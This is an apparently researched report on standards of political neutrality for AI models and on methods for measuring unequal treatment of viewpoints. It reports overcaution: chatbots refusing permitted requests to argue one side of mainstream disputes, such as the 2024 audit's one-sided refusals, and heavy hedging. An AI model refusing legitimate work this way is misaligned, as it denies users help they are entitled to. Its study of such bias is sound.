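In August 2017 the BBC interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former finance minister who was skeptical of climate policy. He wrongly said that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. Ofcom found that the BBC had broken its rules because the presenter had not sufficiently challenged this false claim, not because the BBC had given Lawson airtime.

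A word like "appropriate" doesn't specify how many minutes or words to allow. It works tolerably for broadcasters because editors decide and a regulator can question them afterwards. Broadcasters may also balance one program with another in the same series. Someone who asks an assistant about fluoride may read only one answer, and no regulator will review it.

### Asking the people who hold the view

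An assistant's maker could instead ask people on each side whether an answer is fair. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called *maximum equal approval*. Under this standard, people approve of an answer to a controversial question if they say it fairly includes their perspective, and the best answer is the one with the highest approval that is equal, as a percentage, on each side.

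To apply it, researchers would survey both sides about several drafts. Suppose 80% of fluoridation's supporters and 35% of its opponents approve of one draft, while 60% of each group approve of another. The second draft wins, although fewer supporters approve of it. Respondents judge only whether a draft represents their view fairly, so they may approve of one that also presents other views.

Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, reached this standard after rejecting simpler ones. A company could train a chatbot to have no effect on anyone's opinions, but it would then have to hide or argue against any good evidence that might persuade people. Requiring it to say only true things is not enough either, because carefully selected facts can deceive people. He therefore doesn't treat the shift toward Biden that Potter and colleagues measured as proof of bias. In his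 view, it matters whether the chatbots moved voters with good arguments or by leaving something out.

Maximum equal approval can give a hostile group something like a heckler's veto. Suppose a plain statement that vaccines do not cause autism is approved by 90% of people who believe this and 10% of those who don't, while a vague answer is approved by 40% of each group. The vague answer scores higher because one group dislikes the accurate one. Stray concedes that the method won't always give an ideal result and defends it as a democratic default "in the absence of more specific knowledge", which leaves room to set the method aside when the evidence is clear. Someone must also decide which groups count as sides, and that decision determines whether a group with 3% support has as much influence as one with 97% or none at all.

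The *ideological Turing test* also uses a view's supporters as judges. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011, adapting Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In Caplan's version, someone answers questions while pretending to hold an opponent's beliefs, and passes if real believers can't pick out the impostor. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the company applies the idea to Claude, which should describe a political view so accurately that people who hold it would agree with the description.

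This test measures how well an assistant states a view, not how much space the view gets. An assistant could pass with three excellent sentences at the end of a long answer. Pi's answer about transgender athletes would fail, because few people who oppose transgender women's participation would describe their own reasons as based on inaccurate information. But supporters of a position do not always share reasons. A Catholic theologian and a secular disability campaigner may both oppose assisted dying without recognizing each other's arguments as their own.

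Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) describe a further standard, *Overton pluralism*, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. An assistant fully meets the standard if its response includes every reasonable answer to a question. On a question like how to reduce crime, such a response could be much more informative than a choice between two parties' programs.

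Overton pluralism has no rule for dividing space among the reasonable answers, so an assistant could give the same number of words to a position that 5% of specialists hold and one that 80% hold. The boundary between reasonable and unreasonable answers matters even more, because an assistant may leave out anything beyond it. If the people who draw that boundary treat unpopular views as unreasonable, the standard does not protect those views, which are the most likely to need protection.

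### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI publishes the most detailed rules of any developer in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explicitly embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. The Spec of October 27, 2025 puts this into practice by forbidding models to steer users toward an agenda, including through psychological manipulation or "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also treats refusal to discuss a polarizing topic as a kind of agenda, on the grounds that refusing implicitly endorses the status quo.

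When a topic has several perspectives, the 2025 Spec tells the model to give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Other instructions depend on the type of question:

- On factual questions, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give relevant context, including laws and cultural perspectives, and generally not take a stance.
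- On fundamental human rights violations such as slavery or genocide, it should say clearly that they are wrong.

OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality". Its example is a user who asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The model should say yes without calling this a complex question with many perspectives.

These are defaults for open questions. If a user asks for one side, the model should generally write it, wherever that side falls on the spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's sample argument for limiting city buildings to three stories has no caveat. Its sample argument that Stalin was a good leader begins by acknowledging that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. So the company approves of some hedging, apparently depending on how serious the subject is. Its samples do not show how a model should distinguish a serious subject from one that merely angers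 people.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also change the default. In another sample, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so without telling the user about the instruction. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to intentionally use system prompts to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also says that only explicit instructions can override objectivity, whereas a model may adjust its tone based on hints.

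People seem to like the principle more than some of its applications. OpenAI compared people's preferences among answers with a model's rankings based on the Spec. The two matched about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Disputes over minority views are also most common in politics and pseudoscience.

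### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the five values that now organize the document, including honesty and transparency. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity is one of the stronger defaults OpenAI kept while dropping most of its detailed guidance on style.

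The model also may not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. OpenAI wrote largely the same thing in March about explicit instructions, but it matters more now because, in the new Spec, OpenAI also tells the model to learn about users' preferences from past conversations and memories. Someone whose earlier chats suggest hostility to vaccines should still get the ordinary answer about vaccine safety unless they explicitly ask for something else.

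Neither news summary mentions the rule about acceptance and evidential support, so its wording may have changed even though the default it belonged to survives. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

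### What other developers ask for

Anthropic puts more emphasis on equal treatment. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that the company wants Claude to treat competing political views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". In the system prompt, Anthropic told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, use neutral terms, and be able to pass the ideological Turing test. Roytburg places the announcement amid the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", but notes that Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024.

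Equal depth and proportional attention can require different answers. If a user asks Claude to argue for a policy in one essay and against it in another, equal depth means two good essays, even if one side has far fewer supporters. If a user asks a single open question, giving each side equal depth could produce false balance. Anthropic addresses this in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, where it reserves Claude's reticence mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. It wants Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic has also admitted that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

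xAI has at times come close to reversing Wikipedia's rule. In a system prompt it published in May 2025, the company told Grok, "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." A prompt from that July told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. Taken literally, the instructions required substantiation, so they did not ask for those posts. But a model that learns to distrust mainstream sources needs some other way to tell good evidence from bad, and the prompt didn't supply one.

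Under Google's published approach, Gemini should offer several perspectives on contested political and moral topics unless the user requests a particular one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". The phrase implies that an issue has two sides, which is also a problem with equal time.

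### When acceptance and evidence disagree

OpenAI's 2025 rule works well when a view's acceptance matches the strength of its evidence. Most people accept that the Earth is round, for example, and the evidence supports them. The rule is harder to apply to a well-supported but unpopular view, which would get more space based on its evidence but less based on how few people accept it.

Suppose 20% of people accept a view and the evidence favors it over its only rival by 60 to 40. In a 400-word answer, allocating words by acceptance alone would give the view 80 words, and allocating them by evidence alone would give it 240. Averaging the two shares gives 40%, or 160 words. Multiplying them is an equally reasonable reading of "proportionately". The view scores 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and its rival scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the view gets 0.12 ÷ 0.44, about 27%, or 109 words. Nobody can measure evidence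 this precisely, but even if someone could, the rule would allow anything from 80 to 240 words.

The rule also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 88% of scientists in a large American scientific association thought genetically modified foods were safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. The view that these foods are safe was therefore a minority view among the public but close to a consensus among the scientists.

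If the rule counts public acceptance, a large enough group can reduce an opinion's space simply by disliking it, without offering an argument against it. This resembles a heckler's veto more closely than anything in the evidential half of the rule does, although the group doesn't have to threaten or even complain.

It is still useful to know how widely a view is accepted. Specialists' opinions are a good, if imperfect, guide to evidence that an assistant may have misread, and a check on a model that has confidently reached a strange conclusion. Users also often want to know what most people think. An assistant can meet both needs by reporting acceptance as a fact, for instance by saying in one sentence that most specialists reject a theory and why. It can then decide how much space to give the theory based on the evidence.

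### A rejected claim

The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism has failed repeated tests. A Danish study published in 2019 followed 657,461 children and found no increase in autism among those who had the vaccine. Under equal time, an assistant would give the claim half of an answer about vaccine safety. Under due weight, it would give the claim a sentence, and under due impartiality, it could describe the claim but would have to correct it. Under Overton pluralism, it would probably leave the claim out as unreasonable.

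Due weight is harder to judge when an official source changes its position. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, under a health secretary who had long criticized vaccines, revised its website to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. An assistant that relied on a fixed list of authorities might have started treating the question as open, although the Danish data had not changed.

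Someone who asks why people believe the vaccine causes autism needs a different answer from someone who asks whether it does. A good explanation would mention the 1998 paper that started the scare, which the journal later retracted, and the fact that parents often first notice signs of autism at around the age when children get the vaccine. Parents who believe the claim should recognize their own reasoning in the explanation, as the ideological Turing test requires. OpenAI's 2025 rules fit this approach. Under them, the model may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but it should not issue a blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user. In August 2026 the company clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

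The 2025 Spec is less clear about a user who wants a persuasive essay arguing that a vaccine causes autism. OpenAI tells its models to present perspectives from any point on "an opinion spectrum", but whether a vaccine causes autism is a question of fact.

### A live scientific dispute

Fluoridation is a better test of proportionality because its opponents make several arguments that vary in quality. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that fluoride levels above 1.5 milligrams per liter are associated with lower IQ in children. American water systems aim for 0.7, and the program found too little data to judge that level. A Cochrane review that year found that fluoridation may prevent less tooth decay now than it did before fluoride toothpaste became common. Some opponents also object on moral grounds that a city should not medicate people without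 their consent, and dental trials can't settle that question.

A single percentage for "the opposing view" on fluoridation would combine three arguments. Under due weight, an assistant would give reasonable space to the uncertainty about children's development, because reliable sources discuss it, and none to the idea that fluoridation is a plot. The objection about consent would need a standard suited to moral disagreement.

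An argument also needs a minimum number of words to make sense, whatever its proportional share. An assistant could state the program's finding, including the gap between 1.5 and 0.7 milligrams, in about 40 words. The earlier example had 35 words left after its caveats, which might just cover that finding but would leave no room for tooth decay or consent. By this standard, the passage was too short, even though dentists overwhelmingly support fluoridation. The assistant could fix it by adding a few dozen words, without giving opponents half the answer.

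### A minority moral view

Evidence is less help in deciding how much space to give the view that killing animals for food is wrong. Research can establish how much pain a pig feels, but not how much that pain should matter. About 5% of Americans told Gallup in 2023 that they were vegetarian or vegan, so an assistant that allotted space by public behavior would give the view 20 words out of 400. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 45% favored vegetarianism or veganism when asked what it is permissible to eat. If philosophers count as reliable sources, the view deserves close to half the answer, but many people would deny that philosophers are experts on right and wrong the way dentists are experts on teeth.

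Equal depth is more attractive here than in the vaccine case because false balance requires evidence that strongly favors one side. If there is no such evidence, giving a small group's argument as much care as the majority's does not mislead readers about the facts. Overton pluralism and the ideological Turing test also work fairly well. An assistant could include the vegetarian view among the reasonable ones and describe it in terms vegetarians would endorse, while mentioning that most people eat meat.

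The history of slavery is also a reason not to let acceptance decide moral questions. In the early eighteenth century, opponents of slavery were a small minority in Britain and its colonies. An assistant that gave views space according to how widely they were accepted would have given most of its answer to slavery's defenders. OpenAI now tells its models to call slavery plainly wrong, but a company can make such an exception only for wrongs that its own society already recognizes.

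### Can an assistant be neutral at all?

Many researchers think complete neutrality is impossible. An assistant has to call a tax on inheritances an "estate tax", a "death tax" or something else, and it has to put one argument before another. It must also decide whether a question is controversial before it can apply any special standard, and that may be the very thing people are disputing. If 90% of reliable sources support one of two views, no answer can meet both the equal-time and due-weight standards.

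Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and colleagues (2025) accept this conclusion in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It*. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. An answer that uses the terms both sides use is more neutral than one that uses only one side's terms, even if neither is perfectly neutral. Their eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality include presenting several reasonable views, disclosing a system's slant, and encouraging a range of models so that no single slant dominates.

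The list also includes refusing to answer. A refusal can treat both sides alike, but OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as an agenda in itself. Both positions have merit. If a user asks which party to vote for, an assistant can decline without hiding anything, because the user can still ask what each party proposes. But refusing to discuss Tiananmen, as the Chinese models did in the 2025 test, favors one side.

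The impossibility argument is weaker as a reason not to try. Boykoff's later study found that newspapers had greatly reduced false balance in a few years, without first agreeing on a definition of neutrality. A company can also state which standard it follows for which kinds of question. Users could then tell whether an assistant is breaking its own rule or following a rule they dislike. OpenAI partly does this by separating factual from moral questions, but if an assistant is instructed to weigh acceptance and evidence together, users don't know what to expect when the two conflict.

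## How is unequal treatment of viewpoints measured?

Users can hold a company to a published standard only if someone can check whether its assistant follows it. Researchers check in four main ways: they give models political questionnaires, send them matching requests for opposing views, ask people from different parties which way an answer leans, and record which side's arguments an answer contains. Matching requests test the concern about a heckler's veto most directly, because they show how an assistant treats two users who want opposite things. The other methods mostly measure which way an assistant leans when nobody has asked it to take a particular side.

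### Political questionnaires

Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent picks one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site converts the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian. The test is easy to run, and its scores are easy to compare across models.

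Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined what those numbers depend on. Ten of the twelve earlier papers that gave language models the Political Compass Test used prompts that forced the model to choose. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models they tried gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave only one. When the researchers read invalid answers, they found that most set out both sides. Forcing a choice therefore hides how the assistant normally behaves with users.

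Trivial changes in wording also affected the scores. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, it scored about twice as far from the center on both scales. The shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's chart, although the model stayed in the left-libertarian quarter.

Röttger and colleagues then asked two models to take a clear stance on the same propositions in blog posts, opinion pieces and similar formats. On about a third of the propositions, each model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in prose. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. This pattern suggests acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with any statement, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists as a risk of agree-or-disagree scales. A model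 with this tendency can seem to hold whatever political views the quiz's statements express.

These models date from 2023, but researchers give newer ones the same quiz. *The Hidden Bias* (2025), which uses the quiz, warns that nobody has scientifically validated it and that its scoring rules are not public. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) relies on a reconstruction of those rules and adds that the quiz suits Western politics best and covers few current issues.

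A flawed quiz might still rank models correctly, since they all answer the same questions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites a study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in results and phrasing explained under 2%. But a ranking doesn't show where neutral is. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models looked fairly moderate compared with American legislators and judges, but every model fell on the Democratic side when compared with ordinary voters. Even a score in the exact center wouldn't show that a model is neutral, because moderate opinions are political positions too, as Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out.

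Questionnaires also don't measure how well an assistant helps people with different viewpoints, which matters most here. An assistant could choose the left-wing answer to all 62 propositions and still write an excellent essay for a conservative who asked for one.

### Paired prompts

Paired prompts are two requests that differ only in asking for opposing viewpoints. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* is a public set of these pairs covering 150 American political topics. The requests range from formal essays to funny stories, because an assistant may argue for both sides in an essay but joke about only one.

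A grader, usually another language model, compares the two answers and decides whether one is better or both are similarly helpful. It also rates each answer from 1 to 5 for refusal and, separately, for hedging. On the hedging scale, 1 means a direct argument and 5 means an answer so qualified that its position is hard to find. Caveats do not count toward refusal, so an assistant can comply fully and still hedge heavily.

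Call the two sides A and B, and let N be the number of pairs. Let b be the number of pairs in which the assistant refused only side A's request, and c the number in which it refused only side B's. The main measures are then:

- Refusal gap = (refusals on side A − refusals on side B) ÷ N = (b − c) ÷ N
- One-sided refusal rate = (b + c) ÷ N
- Hedging gap = average hedging on side A − average hedging on side B
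- Even-handedness score = pairs in which the grader judges the answers equal ÷ N

The refusal gap is signed, so refusals on opposite sides cancel out. If an assistant is tested on 100 topics and refuses only side A on ten and only side B on ten others, its refusal gap is zero but its one-sided refusal rate is 20%. The refusal gap is the figure to use for whether the assistant favors a party, and the one-sided refusal rate is the figure for how often it helps only one side of a topic.

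Anthropic's version of the even-handedness score counts a pair of answers as even-handed if the grader assigns a probability above 0.5 to "similarly helpful". For refusals and hedging, Anthropic averages the scores of the two answers in each pair. Those averages show how often an assistant refuses or hedges, but not which side gets more refusals or hedging. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same grading instructions but subtracts one side's score from the other's, which shows the direction of any difference.

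Refusals make the hedging gap harder to measure because they contain no argument to hedge. Researchers have to decide whether to give them the top hedging score or leave them out. If they leave refusals out, an assistant that refuses its hardest requests on one side may appear to hedge less on that side.

### Twelve refusals against four

Suppose a researcher sends an assistant 100 pairs of prompts, and it refuses 12 requests on side A and 4 on side B. The refusal gap is 12% − 4% = 8 percentage points. To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher might treat the two sides as separate samples:

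8 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 100) × 100 = 8 ± 7.4

That gives a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 15.4 points. With only 100 prompts per side, the true gap could be negligible or almost twice the measured one.

The calculation also ignores the pairing. With totals of 12 and 4, the assistant could have refused both requests in four pairs and only side A's in another eight, never refused both requests in the same pair, or done anything in between. For N pairs, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ N) ÷ N, so the researcher needs to know how many times the assistant refused only side A's request (b) and only side B's (c).

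| | Refusals overlap fully | Refusals never overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both refused | 4 | 0 |
| Only side A refused (b) | 8 | 12 |
| Only side B refused (c) | 0 | 4 |
| Neither refused | 88 | 84 |
| Refusal gap | 8 points | 8 points |
| One-sided refusal rate | 8% | 16% |
| Paired 95% interval | 2.7 to 13.3 points | 0.3 to 15.7 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.008 | 0.077 |

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the assistant treated the two sides differently. It gives the probability that a fair coin would split those pairs at least as unevenly. That probability is less than 1% for a split of eight to nothing, but almost 8% for a split of twelve to four, which most researchers would not treat as firm evidence. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a study publishes only the total for each side, because the totals differ by eight in both.

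Both intervals are calculated as if the 100 pairs were a random sample of the requests that matter, but researchers usually write the pairs themselves, and the intervals don't account for bias in their choice of prompts.

### The grader's own slant

Models that grade political answers may have political leanings or apply the grading instructions differently. Anthropic found that its main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on even-handedness in 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed in only 85% of pairs in a similar exercise. High agreement is easier to reach when most pairs are even-handed, as they were here. Two graders that each call 90% of pairs even-handed would agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.55 for the two models.

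The graders disagreed partly about what counts as help. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer merely said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Amayuelas and colleagues found similar disagreement when three models graded the same 2,419 pairs. Google's grader called 85.9% of them even-handed, and OpenAI's called 97.2% even-handed. The researchers checked 12 disagreements by hand and sided with Google's grader in 11, often because one answer had listed the requested arguments only to rebut them.

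The third grader, Cohere's Command A, rated pairs of its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two graders did. It also seemed to have applied the refusal scale backwards. Google's and OpenAI's graders showed almost no favoritism toward their own answers, so self-grading doesn't always skew the scores, but researchers have to check whether it does. Even-handedness scores from different graders are not comparable. In this audit, the direction of the imbalance and the topics where it was worst were the same under all three graders, so those findings are more reliable than the headline percentage.

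### Ratings from both parties

Three political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, had people judge AI models' answers to political questions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they asked 24 models from eight companies 30 questions, such as whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each.

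Using raters from both parties helps separate a slant that nearly everyone notices from one that only its opponents see. In this case, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. One answer from an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A rater who had never thought about deterrence might not notice the omission when reading that answer alone, but could if the competing answer discussed it.

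The researchers told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they were measuring how users perceive the models' default slant, not the companies' motives. Hall concedes that an answer people consider neutral may be inaccurate. The researchers also found that people preferred answers from models told to be neutral, and that those answers used more words like "complex" and "balance". A company that trained its assistant to please such raters could end up with one that hedges everything. Because the raters saw answers to open questions, their judgments do not show whether an assistant would write a one-sided essay on request.

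### Counting whose arguments appear

A simpler method is to ask an open political question and code the answer as containing arguments from only the left, only the right, or both. This takes less judgment than rating slant, and it catches complete omissions, which a refusal count would miss. But it records only whether an argument is present, so the fluoridation answer that gave opponents 60 of its 400 words would count as "both", just as an equal split would.

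The results also depend heavily on how long the assistant's answers can be. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to replicate a Washington Post test that limited answers to 30 words. The share of GPT-5.5's answers with only left-leaning arguments fell from about 80% to 15.8% when the author lifted the limit, removed the other style instructions and dropped questions about fringe positions. But an answer can mention both sides and still clearly favor one, and stricter scoring found some leftward preference in 72.6% of the remaining answers.

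One test of whether an assistant favors one party included a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favored its left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored its right-leaning one. Dropping fringe questions is reasonable for that purpose, but it excludes views that are unpopular even within their own party, and those may be the views most exposed to a heckler's veto.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a broader approach that scores answers to realistic, open-ended prompts for several kinds of bias. It leaves out answers that use web search, where a separate system selects the sources.

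### Two Swiss tests, two political profiles

A study by Barmettler, an independent researcher, shows how much a result can depend on the test. He first compared 66 models with 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house, using 67 of the 75 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. The questions cover policies such as a national minimum wage. He then had nine leading models vote yes or no on 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026, giving them the government's official information in German, French, Italian or Romansh at three levels of detail.

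On the questionnaire, all 66 models landed close together, left of the parliament's center. The eight leading models that Barmettler could compare on both tests generally agreed most with left-wing parties and less with parties further right. The average rank correlation between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it was −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right. On the referendums, the correlation was +0.34. The models preferred the Social Democrats to the centrist party Die Mitte by 4 percentage points on the questionnaire, but preferred Die Mitte by 22 points on the referendums.

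Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but oppose specific bills. Left-wing parties recommended change more often than other parties did, so a model that usually votes no will look more conservative even if ideology doesn't affect its votes. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against, but Barmettler used short summaries without arguments for this comparison, so exposure to both sides can't explain the shift between the questionnaire and the referendums.

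Memorized results might explain part of it. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 97.9% of the referendums, and its training text may have included news about them. Centrist parties are usually on the winning side of Swiss referendums, so a model that repeated the results would look centrist, although Barmettler argues that remembering them would not move a model toward the center. Models matched the results about as often in votes held after the models' release, which counts against this explanation, though there were few such votes. The two tests also used different answer scales, and both forced a choice.

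Language changed some models' votes. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the referendums, but Mistral did so on only half. Llama voted yes on 65% of them in German and 94% in Italian. Only Llama and Mistral showed reliable effects of language in McNemar tests corrected for the number of comparisons.

Refusal rates varied even more with language and text length. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the referendums when given the short German summary, but on 13% when given the full text. In Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly, it refused to vote on 54%. Grok showed the opposite pattern and refused more often when given longer texts. In the two more detailed conditions, it refused 50–73% of the time in French and 22–27% in German, compared with less than 9% in all other cases. Mistral refused 42% of the short Romansh prompts.

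Some of these may not have been refusals in the ordinary sense. Barmettler told the models to answer with one word and coded ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refusals, so a thoughtful discussion of a referendum would have counted as a refusal. He also excluded Gemini from the main comparison on both tests because it refused so often. That is a sensible way to measure lean, but the lean scores describe only models that answered often enough to be included.

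### Wording and mismatched pairs

Paired prompts avoid forced choices but are still sensitive to wording. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) cites work in which rewording a bias test's templates, without changing their meaning, substantially changed the result. To measure how large such effects can be, Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its supporting and opposing ones. Differences among prompts on the same topic, for the same model and in the same language, accounted for 88% of the variation. Language explained 62% of the remaining, systematic variation, and the choice of model explained 12%.

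The figure barely changed when the researchers reduced the randomness in the models' output, so that randomness was not the main cause. One prompt per side is therefore weak evidence about a topic. Even ten neutral passages gave an unreliable estimate for any single combination of model, language and topic, though the pattern across all combinations was stable. The researchers translated their prompts only once, so their word choices could explain part of the language effect.

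A pair can also be unequal before the assistant writes anything. Amayuelas and colleagues asked models to argue for and against "medical services" and "democratic governance". Few people oppose medical services, so a weak essay against them would be little evidence of bias. In their data, "for" is also usually the left-wing side on "migration flows" but may be the right-wing side on "security measures", so an average across topics does not measure partisan lean.

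In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired subjects (such as socialism with capitalism, and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan) instead of positions, and asked for praise and criticism of each. Comparing the answers reveals double standards that a single answer would hide. But Obama and Reagan had different records, so a fair historian might criticize one more than the other.

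### What a gap can and cannot establish

An assistant can get a perfect even-handedness score by being equally unhelpful to both sides. Under the instructions that Amayuelas and colleagues adapted from Anthropic, declining both requests counts as consistent treatment. Claude 2, which declined all eighteen requests for Facebook posts in the January 2024 test, would have had a refusal gap of zero. Equal scores can also hide false balance in answers to factual questions.

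Phan and colleagues try to prevent the first problem by measuring both how symmetrical the rhetoric is and how helpful the answers are. A model that adds heavy caveats to every answer scores well on symmetry and badly on helpfulness, while one that adopts whatever slant the prompt invites does the reverse. But their helpfulness measure is an average over individual answers. If partial help counts for half, a model that fully helps one side and never helps the other scores the same as one that partially helps both. Researchers therefore need to report each side's results as well as the average.

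An unequal score can reflect differences in evidence or risk rather than bias. Suppose that eight of the twelve requests refused on side A asked the assistant to write that a vaccine causes autism, and the matching requests on side B asked it to write the opposite. The assistant would have refused side A more often, but the evidence might explain why. Other pairs might differ in how much harm the text could do. Removing both kinds of pairs would show whether a gap remained among claims with similar support and similar risks.

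Even if a gap remains after this check, its cause is still unknown. To test for a heckler's veto, researchers would have to keep the evidence and the risk constant and vary only how much hostility the view attracts. Experiments that swap one country's name for another in an otherwise identical request come closer to this than most pairs of political requests do. Internal company records could provide more direct evidence, such as a message telling staff to stop the assistant from making an argument because the company expects complaints.

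## Do current assistants treat opposing political views unequally?

They do, but less often by refusing requests than in 2024. Most leading assistants will now argue either side of a mainstream political dispute. They still tend to add more caveats when arguing against something than when arguing for it, and some mostly give one side's arguments when a user asks an open question. These results vary widely by model and test, and companies have since released newer versions of most of the models tested.

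### The audits of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama tested five chatbots, which complied with an average of 59% of their prompts. AI21 Labs' chatbot complied with 93%, ChatGPT with 71%, Gemini and Pi with 46% each, and Claude 2 with 36%. Nearly all the refusals were of requests to write Facebook posts. When the prompt asked only what arguments some people make, four of the chatbots always answered, and Gemini answered seven times out of ten.

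The 18 posts formed nine opposing pairs, which makes 45 pairs across the five chatbots. The chatbots declined both posts in 21 pairs and wrote both in 11. In the other 13 pairs, or 29%, they wrote only one of the two, and every time they declined the position more common among American conservatives:

- excluding transgender women from women's tournaments (four chatbots)
- prohibiting abortion (four)
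- blaming Covid-19 on a leak from a Chinese laboratory (three)
- opposing measures against systemic racism (one)
- opposing quotas for women in positions of power (one)

The split of thirteen to nothing is weaker evidence than it looks because the results were not independent. Three topics account for eleven of the thirteen, and the researchers chose the topics. A list with more left-wing positions that attract angry complaints might have produced some refusals in the other direction.

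The 2025 follow-up found far fewer refusals from Anthropic's and Google's models. It used more prompts than the first audit, so some of the drop could come from the choice of requests. Phan and colleagues avoided this problem in May 2026 by giving old and new models the same requests. On their measure of helpfulness, Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, scored 24.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%.

Over the same period, Claude's score for treating paired subjects symmetrically fell from 48.6% to 39.3%. Some of this unequal treatment may have become visible only once Claude began to answer, because a model that declines nearly everything gives a grader little to compare. Progress has also been uneven. OpenAI's helpfulness score fell from 86.8% for GPT-5 to 50.8% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 76.3% for GPT-5.5.

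### Even-handedness scores

In November 2025 Anthropic published even-handedness scores for six models, based on 1,350 pairs of requests for opposing positions. Roytburg's article on the announcement led with Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 94%, but three other models scored higher. Phan and colleagues later tested newer models with the same public prompts. They also reported how often each model refused and how often it added counterarguments or caveats when asked for one side.

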